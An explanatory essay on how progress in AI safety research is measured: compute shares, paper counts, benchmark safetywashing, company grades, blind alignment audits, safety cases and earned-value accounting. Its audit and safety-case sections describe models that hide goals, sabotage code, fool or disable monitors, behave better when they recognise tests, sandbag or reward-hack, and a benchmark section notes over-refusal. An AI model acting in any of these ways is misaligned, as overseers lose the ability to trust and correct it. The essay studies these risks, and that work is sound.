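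Larsen and Dean think the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail. How well the system could measure safety compute depends on whether the error is 6% of all the company's compute or 6% of each figure. If it is 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the whole 4% for non-capabilities R&D in their first example. The auditor could then confirm that capabilities took most of the compute, but could say almost nothing about how much went to safety. If it is 6% of each figure, the 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

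### What counts as safety compute

Some work makes a model both safer and more useful. In 2023 OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among its alignment techniques. In this method, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have good commercial reasons to use it.

Reuters reports that Anthropic counts work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. Dean and Larsen are stricter. They count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, although elsewhere they allow non-capabilities R&D a "minimal" effect. A project that helped safety a lot and capabilities somewhat less would probably be safety work for Anthropic and capabilities work for Dean and Larsen. Anthropic calls its 6% figure conservative, but Dean and Larsen's rule might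 well produce a lower one.

Safeguard classifiers are programs that check for misuse of a model. Dean and Larsen list them separately from R&D. Counting them as non-capabilities R&D would double safety compute in their first example, from 4% to 8% of the total. But running a classifier is not research, and the compute it needs depends on how much customers use the model. In both examples, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. A company could therefore more than double its spending on classifiers just by gaining customers, without learning anything new about safety. In the invented programme, training Team B's monitor was research. If the monitor had worked, the company would then have had to run it on its code every day, which might soon have cost more than the research.

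Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are harder to classify. Infobae lists them as part of Anthropic's safety work, along with alignment and interpretability. Dean and Larsen count them as internal use of the company's own models, which they divide by whether the work significantly affects capabilities. By that rule, testing whether a model will help somebody make a biological weapon is probably safety compute, while a test of programming skill used to choose between training methods is capabilities compute. A hacking test could be either, because the company can use it both to detect a dangerous ability and to train a model that programs better.

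In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a standard classification for laws or voluntary commitments that limit capabilities compute. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress, it should still work if companies relabel or adjust their projects, and experts should be able to apply it without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three criteria, but they prefer a narrower definition. It would leave companies compute for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if it proved too hard to judge what qualifies.

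Westover and Sheffield deliberately lean towards classifying work as capabilities, because the limit stops working if a company can pass off capabilities research as safety. They consider it much more acceptable to class harmless work as capabilities, since the company only loses some compute. They also think the classification of activities that use hardly any compute matters little, and they stress that their definition is not a perfect measure of whether an activity will improve capabilities.

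This is a sensible way to design a limit, but a figure for safety effort that follows the same rules will be too low, because it will leave out most mixed work and barely count research that depends on people. Readers can treat it as a lower bound. The bias may also change over time, which would distort trends. For example, if a company removed the small part of a mixed project that helps capabilities, the rest of the project would move into the safety total even though the amount of safety research had hardly changed.

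### When the safety share rises

A reported rise in safety's share of a company's R&D compute shows that its safety research has progressed only if the company measured the share correctly and the total amount of safety compute also rose. The extra compute must also have produced more results, and the results must have grown faster than the need for them.

Suppose the invented company used 1,000,000 GPU-hours (in a common unit) for R&D in the first half-year and gave 60,000 of them (6%) to its safety programme. It reports that the programme's share was 9% in the second half-year.

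A company could increase its reported safety compute by relabelling existing work. If it reclassifies a 30,000 GPU-hour project on making answers more reliable as safety, the total rises from 60,000 to 90,000 GPU-hours, although nobody's work has changed. The random sample of 30 projects in Dean and Larsen's proposal would almost certainly include this project, because it makes up a third of the reported safety compute, though readers might still disagree about whether it counts as safety. But if relabelled work made up only 2% of the total, 30 independent draws would miss all of it more than half the time (0.98^30 ≈ 55%).

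Even if the share is right, the amount of compute given to safety may have fallen. If the company moved chips from research to customers and its R&D total dropped to 600,000 GPU-hours, 9% would be 54,000, down from 60,000. If its R&D compute doubled instead, 9% would be 180,000, three times the earlier amount. Larsen and Dean recommend moving chips from research to customers. Between their two examples, non-capabilities work goes from 4% to 11% of all compute, so if the company's total stays the same, the amount rises to 2.75 times what it was. But its share of R&D compute rises more than sixfold, from 5.9% (4 out of 68) to 36.7% (11 out of 30), mostly because capabilities R&D shrinks.

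Suppose the level did triple. The results probably grew by less, because extra chips help only if researchers have worthwhile experiments to run on them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

With the same staff, three times the compute would multiply progress by 3^0.45, or about 1.64. But the model describes AI software in general, and safety research may depend more on people. If the exponent for compute were 0.2, three times the compute would multiply progress by only about 1.25. The gain would also vary between teams. The Superalignment team had ideas it lacked the chips to test, so it could presumably have used extra compute well. If Team B's monitor failed because of a bug, more compute would mostly have let the team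 repeat the mistake.

The need for safety research may have grown as well, and compute is a poor measure of that need. The need depends on what the new models can do, and one good idea about training can make them much more capable with little extra compute. So safety may not be catching up in the invented company, even though safety compute tripled while compute for other R&D nearly doubled, from 940,000 to 1,820,000 GPU-hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may not show whether automating AI research speeds up capabilities more than safety.

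The company passed two of its ten packages in the first half-year, which left eight. If its results grow by 64% in the second half-year, when its safety compute triples, it will pass about three more, leaving five. But if its next model is better at hiding its goals and the company has to add four packages to deal with this, nine will remain, one more than at the start of that half-year.

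## Papers, test scores and verified results

People check the outputs of safety research to very different degrees. A company can publish a blog post that nobody outside it has examined. A conference accepts a paper once a few reviewers approve, but reviewers rarely repeat the experiments. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public test to check the score. In a blind test, researchers must find something only the testers know, so a persuasive write-up cannot help them pass.

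### Counting papers

ETO uses a classifier to count safety papers. Its staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand as safety research or not. They then wrote simple rules, many of them keywords, to predict these labels, and kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they matched. ETO used these rules to label more articles, trained the classifier on those articles, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database.

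ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of AI safety articles published in 2017–2022 at about 30,000, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 for 2018–2023. The yearly number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew, so safety's share was still about 2%. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021.

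*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to count safety papers, based on titles and abstracts, among all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. The number rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place in 2026.

The two counts mostly measure different things. ETO includes research on fairness and on explaining AI systems, which the conference count puts in separate classes. ETO's 2% figure also ends in 2023, before the especially fast growth in the conference share between 2023 and 2024. A company or government could truthfully quote either figure, depending on whether it wanted the field to look neglected or quickly growing.

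In the conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available full text. The search missed some links, so the true 2026 number is somewhat higher, but most of that year's papers still seem to come from researchers whom staffing figures based on a headcount of safety organisations would leave out.

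A classification of company publications had more serious problems. An analyst gave a language model the titles of 378 publications (59 from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind) and asked how likely each was to be about safety. The estimated share of publications about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts much of its safety research on a separate website, which the analyst had not searched. One reader added that companies publish little of their research on making their best language models more capable, whereas Google DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which lowers its safety share. The share therefore depends partly on what a company keeps secret, and would rise to 100% if the company published only its safety research.

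Publishing habits affect ETO's figures too. ETO's *AI safety* page lists the ten companies with the most safety articles in 2019–2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is eighth with 93 articles.

Even a complete count would give every paper equal weight. The conference count included 657 papers on interpretability and nine on AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. That ratio reflects what researchers submit to these conferences, since a great deal of safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts. It isn't a measure of which subject reduces risk more, and a count doesn't measure whether papers are right. In the invented programme, Team A might write one paper about its tool for finding hidden goals, while Team B writes three about its monitor before outsiders test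 it. Team B would then get three times the credit, even though its monitor misses most sabotage.

### Benchmark scores and safetywashing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. HarmBench, for example, has 410 kinds of illegal or harmful behaviour, and testers record how often they can get a model to engage in them. Other people can repeat the test, so a false score is fairly easy to expose. It is harder to tell why a score went up, since a larger model may do better on a safety benchmark just because it understands the questions better.

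In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often improvements in capabilities are presented as improvements in safety, which they call "safetywashing". They scored 26 chat models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral, on twelve capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, reasoning and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted sum of the twelve scores that best separated the models (the first principal component). They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, as each model's capability score.

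They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the rankings of five models differ only in that two neighbours swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite ones give −1.

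For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
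| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −88% |

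Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. Capability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the ETHICS ranking (0.82² ≈ 0.67), so safety research can account for at most a third, and some of that third will be noise. For GCG attacks, capability leaves 92% of the variation unexplained. Around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability.

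The same property can look quite different depending on how researchers score it. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another measure, RMS calibration error, had one of only 20.1% on the same questions. The Brier score adds two terms together: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. For a model with accuracy p that always states confidence c, it is

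(p − c)² + p(1 − p), and lower is better.

The Brier score, where lower is better, can rank a miscalibrated model above a perfectly calibrated one if the miscalibrated model is more accurate. A model that is right 90% of the time but always claims 80% confidence scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, where the first term measures miscalibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

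### Objections and later evidence

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented these findings on a discussion forum, where a commenter called nostalgebraist questioned how it combined correlation with slope, meaning how much a safety score rises as capability rises. If safetywashing needs a score that rises a lot with capability, the slope is what matters. A benchmark on which 26 models score between 80.1% and 80.9%, in exact order of capability, has a correlation of 100%, but no company could advertise much progress on it. A co-author answered that they had focused on correlation to have a standard measure for every benchmark. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to benchmarks such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, whose scores also rose steeply.

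GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was designed for experiments on how people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. In these experiments researchers can keep the model the same and change only the method of supervision, so any improvement is due to the method. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but say researchers often drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. Their objection is a reason to check how each study used GPQA, but it doesn't justify dismissing every result obtained with it.

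If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whether or not safety research caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should leave such problems to capabilities research and work on those that will persist or get worse. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may therefore be an accurate measure of one kind of safety, but it's a bad measure of progress in safety research. It also doesn't measure overall risk, because the same models that avoid more misconceptions know more about bioweapons.

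Later studies support the finding that behaviour does not simply improve with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models with access to tools choose unsafe actions, and found that this tendency was only weakly related to general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models it tested, was among the most prone to unsafe actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, was much less prone to them.

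A single safety score may be misleading. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that they measured three separate abilities. One was strictness in refusing requests. Strict models did better on HarmBench and two similar benchmarks but worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Averaging the four scores would reward strictness three times and penalise it once. A company that left out OR-Bench-Hard could raise its average just by making its model refuse more.

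*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same capability rank models in much the same order, but those that claim to measure the same safety concept do not. The safety benchmarks may still be well made, since a concept like honesty may have several parts. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) looked at benchmarks for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between them. Two of the benchmarks showed a trade-off in a small group of models, but it disappeared in a group of 18. Ren and colleagues used only 26 models, so their exact correlations could also change with a different selection.

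### Risks that benchmarks miss

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they understood it. Of these, 170 (81%) use fixed prompts to test for known and well-understood risks. Another 33 are designed to find new forms of known risks, and five draw on documented problems that safety testers usually ignore. Only two are designed to find entirely unforeseen behaviour, so a model could do well on nearly all the benchmarks and still fail in a way that nobody thought to test. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

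Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, mainly score each answer as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. So on most benchmarks, a model that makes ten rude remarks scores worse than a model that gives one set of usable weapon instructions.

A failure rate also depends on which questions the testers chose. To estimate how often failures happen in real use, Yu and colleagues multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse a type of request by the share of real conversations that involve it. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it was about seven times as likely to fail on sexual content. But only 0.05% of the real conversations they used for comparison involved self-harm,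 while 5.93% involved sexual content. Their formula therefore gives about 1 failure per 100,000 conversations for self-harm (0.022 × 0.0005) and 900 for sexual content (0.152 × 0.0593), or about 800 times as many. (They print 120 rather than 900, which does not follow from their own inputs.) The formula does not account for severity, and one failure on self-harm may be far worse than one on sexual content.

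Companies seem to know that public benchmarks have limits. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their own safety evaluations relied on deliberate attacks, records of real use and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five people cannot represent the industry, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that almost all leading developers publish capability scores while few publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. It adds that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on one safety benchmark in normal use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

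Models may also recognise tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra seems to do so more often than its predecessor. Suppose a model behaves well 70% of the time in real use and 95% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, it scores 75%. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 60% of tests scores 85%. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and Hsu and Arnesen's small experiment did not show it. But the more tests a model recognises, the less we can conclude from comparing its scores with those of earlier models.

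### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than models. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six areas, each covering the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of a possible 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

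The 37 indicators fall roughly into four groups:

| What the indicator scores | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How models have behaved | 5 | Four sets of benchmarks, record of safety incidents |
| Published safety research | 1 | Papers on interpretability or supervision |
| What the company does | 12 | Outside testing, watermarks, internal monitoring |
| Policies, promises and disclosures | 19 | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policy, signed commitments |

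All five indicators of model behavior are in one area, Current Harms, which has nine indicators and counts for a sixth of the overall grade. The experts could weight indicators as they liked, but with equal weights these five would determine about 9% of the grade (5/9 × 1/6), and the indicator for published research about 4%. So a company could improve its grade a lot by publishing better policies, without doing new research or changing its models.

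A company can also get different grades for its test results and its disclosures. Alibaba Cloud got a C− for Current Harms, partly because its benchmark scores were better than the experts expected, but an F for Risk Assessment, which covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders check. Mistral and DeepSeek also got an F for Risk Assessment, and the experts had little to assess. They could not distinguish a company that tests carefully in secret from one that does no tests.

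The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The experts who grade the companies judge whether their documents describe good practice, but do not test whether the companies' monitoring works.

Changes between editions are a weak guide to progress too. Two of the 37 indicators are new, and so is one expert on the panel. The index's table gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+ in the winter of 2025, but its text gives a C+. The company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so the apparent decline could be little more than rounding. The index is more useful for comparing companies at one time. It also shows that even the best grade for Existential Safety, which covers plans and research for controlling much more powerful systems, was a D+.

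### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. The result is hard to dispute because the first team knows the right answer. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the hidden goal was to do whatever the scoring systems used in training would rate highly. The model could describe this goal but did not disclose it. Some of its bad behaviour followed from the goal without being directly trained, as might happen in a model that had picked up a bad goal by accident.

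The successful teams probably relied on the training data because of how the researchers made the model. Sam Marks, who led the experiment, explains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that the training data included documents that more or less stated what was wrong with the model. An auditor who found one would understand most of the problem at once. A developer auditing its own model would have the training data too, but would be lucky to find a document in it that explains the model's secret goal.

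Later work turned the exercise into a repeatable measurement. Anthropic researchers built three AI agents that carry out audits on their own, ran them many times on the same tasks, and varied the tools they could use. A tool's value is then the agents' success rate with it minus their success rate without it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied the audit format to models that deliberately do badly on tests.

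Marks wants such success rates to become the field's standard measure, because researchers now have no good way to tell whether their methods work. People who make AI systems faster can time them, but alignment researchers often learn how well a project went only when they publish it and see how others react. The field therefore depends on the opinions of a few prominent people who disagree with each other. He cites several methods that disturb a model's internal activity to make it reveal what it would otherwise suppress. The researchers behind each method tested it in their own way, so nobody can tell which works best. They could compare the methods by giving each one to the same auditing agent.

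His proposal exposes a weakness in the invented company's criterion for Team A. The company set a pass mark of eight planted goals out of ten but didn't ask how many the outside team would find without the tool. If the team would find seven, the tool could pass while adding almost nothing. Ten models is also a small sample. By the binomial formula, a tool that finds only 60% of hidden goals would still pass about 17% of the time, and a tool that finds 90% would fail about 7% of the time.

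A success rate can also be too high because the test was not really blind. The Anthropic researchers had only one good test model for open-ended audits, so they had to use it both to improve their agents and to score them. Marks warns that the hard part of an audit is thinking of the right suspicion, which is then fairly easy to confirm. Someone who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the agent towards it through the wording of its instructions.

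The biggest doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones. Marks concedes that his team's model was stranger and less coherent than a realistic one, and he thinks it would be frightening if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws. Auditors might then get very good at detecting traces of artificial training.

The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the invented company thinks there is a 10% chance that its next model has a hidden goal. Team A's tool finds 80% of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in the new model, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to

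(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

But if the tool finds 80% of planted goals and only 40% of natural ones, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6.3%,

almost three times as high. The outside test was equally sound in both cases.

Marks suggests also testing auditors on released models whose problems came to light later. Auditors could look for sycophancy in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, or for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task) in Claude Sonnet 3.7. Nobody has a complete list of either model's flaws, so an auditor that reports a new one may have made a mistake or found a real problem that everyone else missed. An AI auditor's training data may also have described the known problems, in which case the test is no longer blind. Natural flaws like these are closer to what the auditor will have to find, but testers can count exactly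 what it missed only when the flaws are planted, so good results on both kinds would be much better evidence than good results on either alone.

### Safety cases as lists of remaining work

Blind auditors answer one narrow question, but anyone deciding whether to use a model needs answers to many. A safety case brings those answers together. Its writer starts with the broad claim that the system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), then breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support or contradict each one. Apollo Research similarly agreed to test four separate claims about OpenAI's models, rather than whether the models are aligned.

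Suppose the invented company wants its next model to write much of the company's own code. Its safety case has to show that the model will not cause serious harm by sabotaging the code:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden goal that would lead it to sabotage code | Team A's tool passed its test and found nothing in this model | Supported |
| A monitor would notice sabotage | Team B's monitor missed most of the planted sabotage | Open |
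| The model could not disable or fool the monitor | None | Open |
| Staff could undo the sabotage before it did serious harm | None | Open |

One claim out of four has support, but the company cannot conclude that it is a quarter of the way to a safe system, because the claims are not equally hard to support. Practising how to restore old code might take a few weeks, while building a monitor that a more capable model can't fool might take years or prove impossible.

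Claims also differ in how much risk they remove, which depends partly on which other claims already have support. With the figures above, Team A's tool reduced the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 2.2%. Suppose the company then finds evidence for the other three claims and is 90% sure of each, independently of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that the protection fails. If a hidden goal would always lead to sabotage, the chance of serious harm falls from 2.2% to about 0.6%. Supporting the first claim lowered the risk by 7.8 percentage points, while supporting the other three together lowered it by 1.6. If the company had started with the other three, they would have cut the risk from 10% to 2.7%, and the audit would have removed only another 2.1 points.

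The number of open claims can rise as the company learns more. If researchers realise that disabling a monitor and fooling it are separate problems, they will split the third claim in two, and the list will have four open claims instead of three. The model is no more dangerous than before, and the new list is better. A company could also keep its list short by leaving the claims vague.

A list can also omit a claim. The one above has no claim about whether the model could persuade an employee to switch off the monitor. Yu and colleagues found that most benchmarks test for risks that people already understand, which suggests that such omissions are common. Because the argument covers one system in one context, claims that had support may need to be checked again for a new model or a new use of the same model.

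For these reasons, the number of open claims does not measure how close the work is to completion, but the list is still useful because it shows which evidence is missing. A company that publishes the list before the work starts cannot easily drop the claim about the monitor after Team B's monitor fails. Outsiders can also ask why the company wants to deploy the model while that claim is open, and that question is harder to avoid than one about how many papers the company has published.

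## Percent complete and how it is calculated

Percent complete is the fraction of a programme said to be done. Boards and funders usually want a single number like this when they ask how far a research programme has got. The invented company has spent 400 of its 1,000 researcher-weeks and passed two of its ten packages, so it could correctly calculate percent complete as 40%, based on the time it has used, or 20%, based on the packages it has finished.

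### How accountants measure unfinished work

Accountants face the same choice when they decide how much of the price of a three-year building contract to record as revenue each year. Companies in many countries follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (IFRS 15, 2014), which allows two types of method.

Output methods measure what the customer has received so far relative to what is still to come, for example by surveying the work or counting milestones. BDO's *IFRS 15*, a guide from an accounting firm, gives the example of a ten-floor building: after two floors, the builder records two tenths of the revenue. Input methods measure what the company has used, such as labour hours, machine hours or money, relative to the total it expects to use. The version that uses money is the cost-to-cost method:

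percent complete = cost to date / total expected cost.

A company's own safety programme has no customer, so IFRS 15 doesn't apply to it, but the reasoning behind the standard carries over fairly well. According to the IFRS Foundation, the boards that wrote it considered output measures the most faithful in principle. They accepted input measures where these cost less and are a reasonable proxy, partly because outputs can be hard to observe. Counting finished units also ignores work in progress, and it may mislead if the units differ in value, as they can when a contract covers both production and design, which is the closer of the two to research.

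With input methods, there "may not be a direct relationship" between what a company uses and what the customer gets, so companies must leave out costs that do not reflect progress. Suppose a builder buys expensive lifts and hands them over long before installing them. Counting their full cost would make the building look nearer to completion than it is, so the builder leaves that cost out. A research programme that paid for all its computing in the first month would have the same problem if it measured progress by money spent.

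Companies also have to leave out unexpected waste, meaning materials or labour that the contract price did not allow for. To apply this rule to the invented programme, suppose the 400 researcher-weeks went on these packages:

| Packages | Weeks spent | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Two that passed, including Team A's tool | 200 | Finished |
| Team B's monitor | 100 | Failed its test |
| Two others | 100 | Half done |
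| The remaining five | 0 | Not begun |

If Team B failed because of a bug and has to start again, its 100 weeks were wasted. The company has done 300 weeks of useful work and needs another 700, so the programme is 30% complete, although it will take 1,100 weeks of work in all. But if Team B ran a careful experiment and found that its method probably doesn't work, its 100 weeks were a normal part of research and count as progress. Trying a different method adds 100 weeks to the total, so the programme is 400/1,100, or 36%, complete.

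Some commenters on the draft rules asked for a clear line between normal and abnormal waste. The boards decided they could not write guidance that would identify wasted costs clearly and consistently. The line is probably even harder to draw in research, where people have to try things that fail.

The cost-to-cost formula also needs an up-to-date estimate of the total, because it divides by expected cost. The company's 40% comes from dividing by its original budget. Under IFRS 15 a contractor has to remeasure its progress at the end of every reporting period, so a contractor that now expected the same work to take 2,000 weeks would have to report 20%.

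### Earned value

Earned value management is one way to estimate percent complete. According to *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015), it grew out of rules that the US Department of Defense set for its contractors in 1967. It compares three quantities in the same unit. Planned value is the budgeted cost of the work that should be finished by now. Earned value is the budgeted cost of the work that is finished, regardless of what that work actually cost. Actual cost is what the programme has spent.

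Suppose the company planned to finish four packages by the end of the first half-year:

| Measure | Formula | Invented programme |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | 4 packages × 100 | 400 weeks |
| Earned value | 2 packages × 100 | 200 weeks |
| Actual cost | Weeks spent | 400 weeks |
| Percent complete | Earned value / total budget | 20% |
| Cost performance index | Earned value / actual cost | 0.5 |
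| Estimate at completion | Total budget / index | 2,000 weeks |

An index of 0.5 means that each week of work has produced half a week's worth of budgeted results. The estimate at completion assumes this rate will continue, so the eight remaining packages will take 200 weeks each. That adds 1,600 weeks to the 400 already spent. The formula doesn't account for researchers getting faster or slower.

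The estimate also shows where the 40% went wrong. If the company divides its 400 weeks by the new total of 2,000 instead of the old budget, cost-to-cost gives 20%, the same as earned value. This always happens when the index supplies the expected total, because

actual cost / (total budget / index) = earned value / total budget.

Managers can also calculate how efficient the rest of the programme must be to stay within budget. The company has 800 weeks of budgeted work left and 600 weeks of budget left to do it, so it needs an index of 800/600, or 1.33, which is more than two and a half times its index so far.

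The US Navy's A-12 stealth bomber had a smaller gap of this kind. Christensen and Heise report in *Cost Performance Index Stability* that its index was 0.76 when the work was 48% complete, and that the remaining work needed an index of 1.22. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in January 1991, when projected costs were about $1 billion over the contract price. Christensen quotes a policy that followed, which requires the manager of any contract at least 15% complete to justify an estimate lower than the one the index gives. Under that rule, the invented company would have to justify any total below 2,000 weeks.

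Dividing earned value by planned value gives a similar index for the schedule, which is also 0.5 here. But the index becomes useless near the end of a project. When all the work is done, both values equal the total budget, so the index is 1 even if the project finishes years behind schedule.

### Credit for half-finished packages

The 20% gives no credit for work in progress. Managers who want to count it can choose among several rules:

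| Rule for unfinished packages | Earned value | Percent complete | Index | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit until a package passes | 200 | 20% | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| Half credit for the two half-done packages, none for Team B | 300 | 30% | 0.75 | 1,333 |
| Half credit when a package starts, the rest when it passes | 350 | 35% | 0.88 | 1,143 |
| Each team's own estimate, with Team B claiming 90% | 390 | 39% | 0.98 | 1,026 |
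| Credit for all budget used | 400 | 40% | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Depending on the rule, the same facts imply that a programme will cost twice its budget or that it is exactly on target. The last rule turns earned value back into an input measure, because a team earns credit just by spending time. The index then stays at 1 until the team overruns its budget, so people can't use it to spot trouble before then.

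The strict rule is also flawed because it counts the 100 weeks spent on the two half-done packages but gives no credit for the work done in them. If every remaining package takes 100 weeks, including Team B's second attempt, the programme will use 1,100 weeks rather than 2,000. The table of definitions in Petter and colleagues avoids this mismatch by counting only the actual cost of completed packages. But that would give the invented company a perfect index of 200/200 and leave Team B's failure out of the figures.

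Smaller packages reduce the problem because less of the work is half done at any time. If the company split each package into ten parts, each with its own tests, the strict rule would miss very little. A set of ten safety evaluations is easy to split this way, but Team B's monitor is harder because nobody can test whether a tenth of it catches sabotage.

The strict rule still seems the best one to publish for safety research, since it is the only one in the table that relies entirely on verified outputs. The company can list the half-done work separately and say that the estimate of 2,000 weeks is probably too high because it leaves that work out.

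### The 90% syndrome

Projects often seem nearly finished for a long time. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) describe the typical case as a project that gets to about 90% on schedule, stalls, and finishes after about twice the planned time. In one example, a computer chip project was planned to take 34 weeks and appeared 79% complete at the deadline. Then tests of the prototype found major problems, tests of the second prototype found more, and the project finished in week 81. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that its products took 225% of the projected time on average, with a standard deviation of 85%.

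Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, studied the problem with a computer simulation and data from a NASA software project. He attributed it to the combination of underestimating the work and measuring progress imprecisely because managers could not see it well.

Underestimation and poor visibility can together make a project look nearly finished for a long time. Suppose a package has a budget of 100 weeks but needs 200. Nobody can see how much of the work is done, so the team reports the share of its budget it has used. After 90 weeks it reports 90%, when the true figure is 45%. The report can rise only another ten points over the remaining 110 weeks. It would be roughly accurate if managers could see how much work was done, or if the budget were right. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, so the combination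 is probably common.

Ford and Sterman emphasise another cause, which is that people find mistakes late. In their model of a development project, finished work goes to a quality check that misses some errors, and other teams then build on the released work. When one of them finds an error, the original team has to fix it, and any work that relied on the faulty part may need fixing too. Engineers told them that checking suffered when time was short. One said of a standard analysis of how parts might fail, "We just don't have time to do it." Ford and Sterman argue that this can delay a project even when it has plenty of staff, in which case adding people won't help much.

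The outside tests in the invented programme should catch some errors before a package counts as finished. Team B might have reported 90% for months, but under the strict rule its monitor received no credit. But if Team A's tool later misses a natural goal, the company will have counted that package as finished too soon.

### Does the index settle early?

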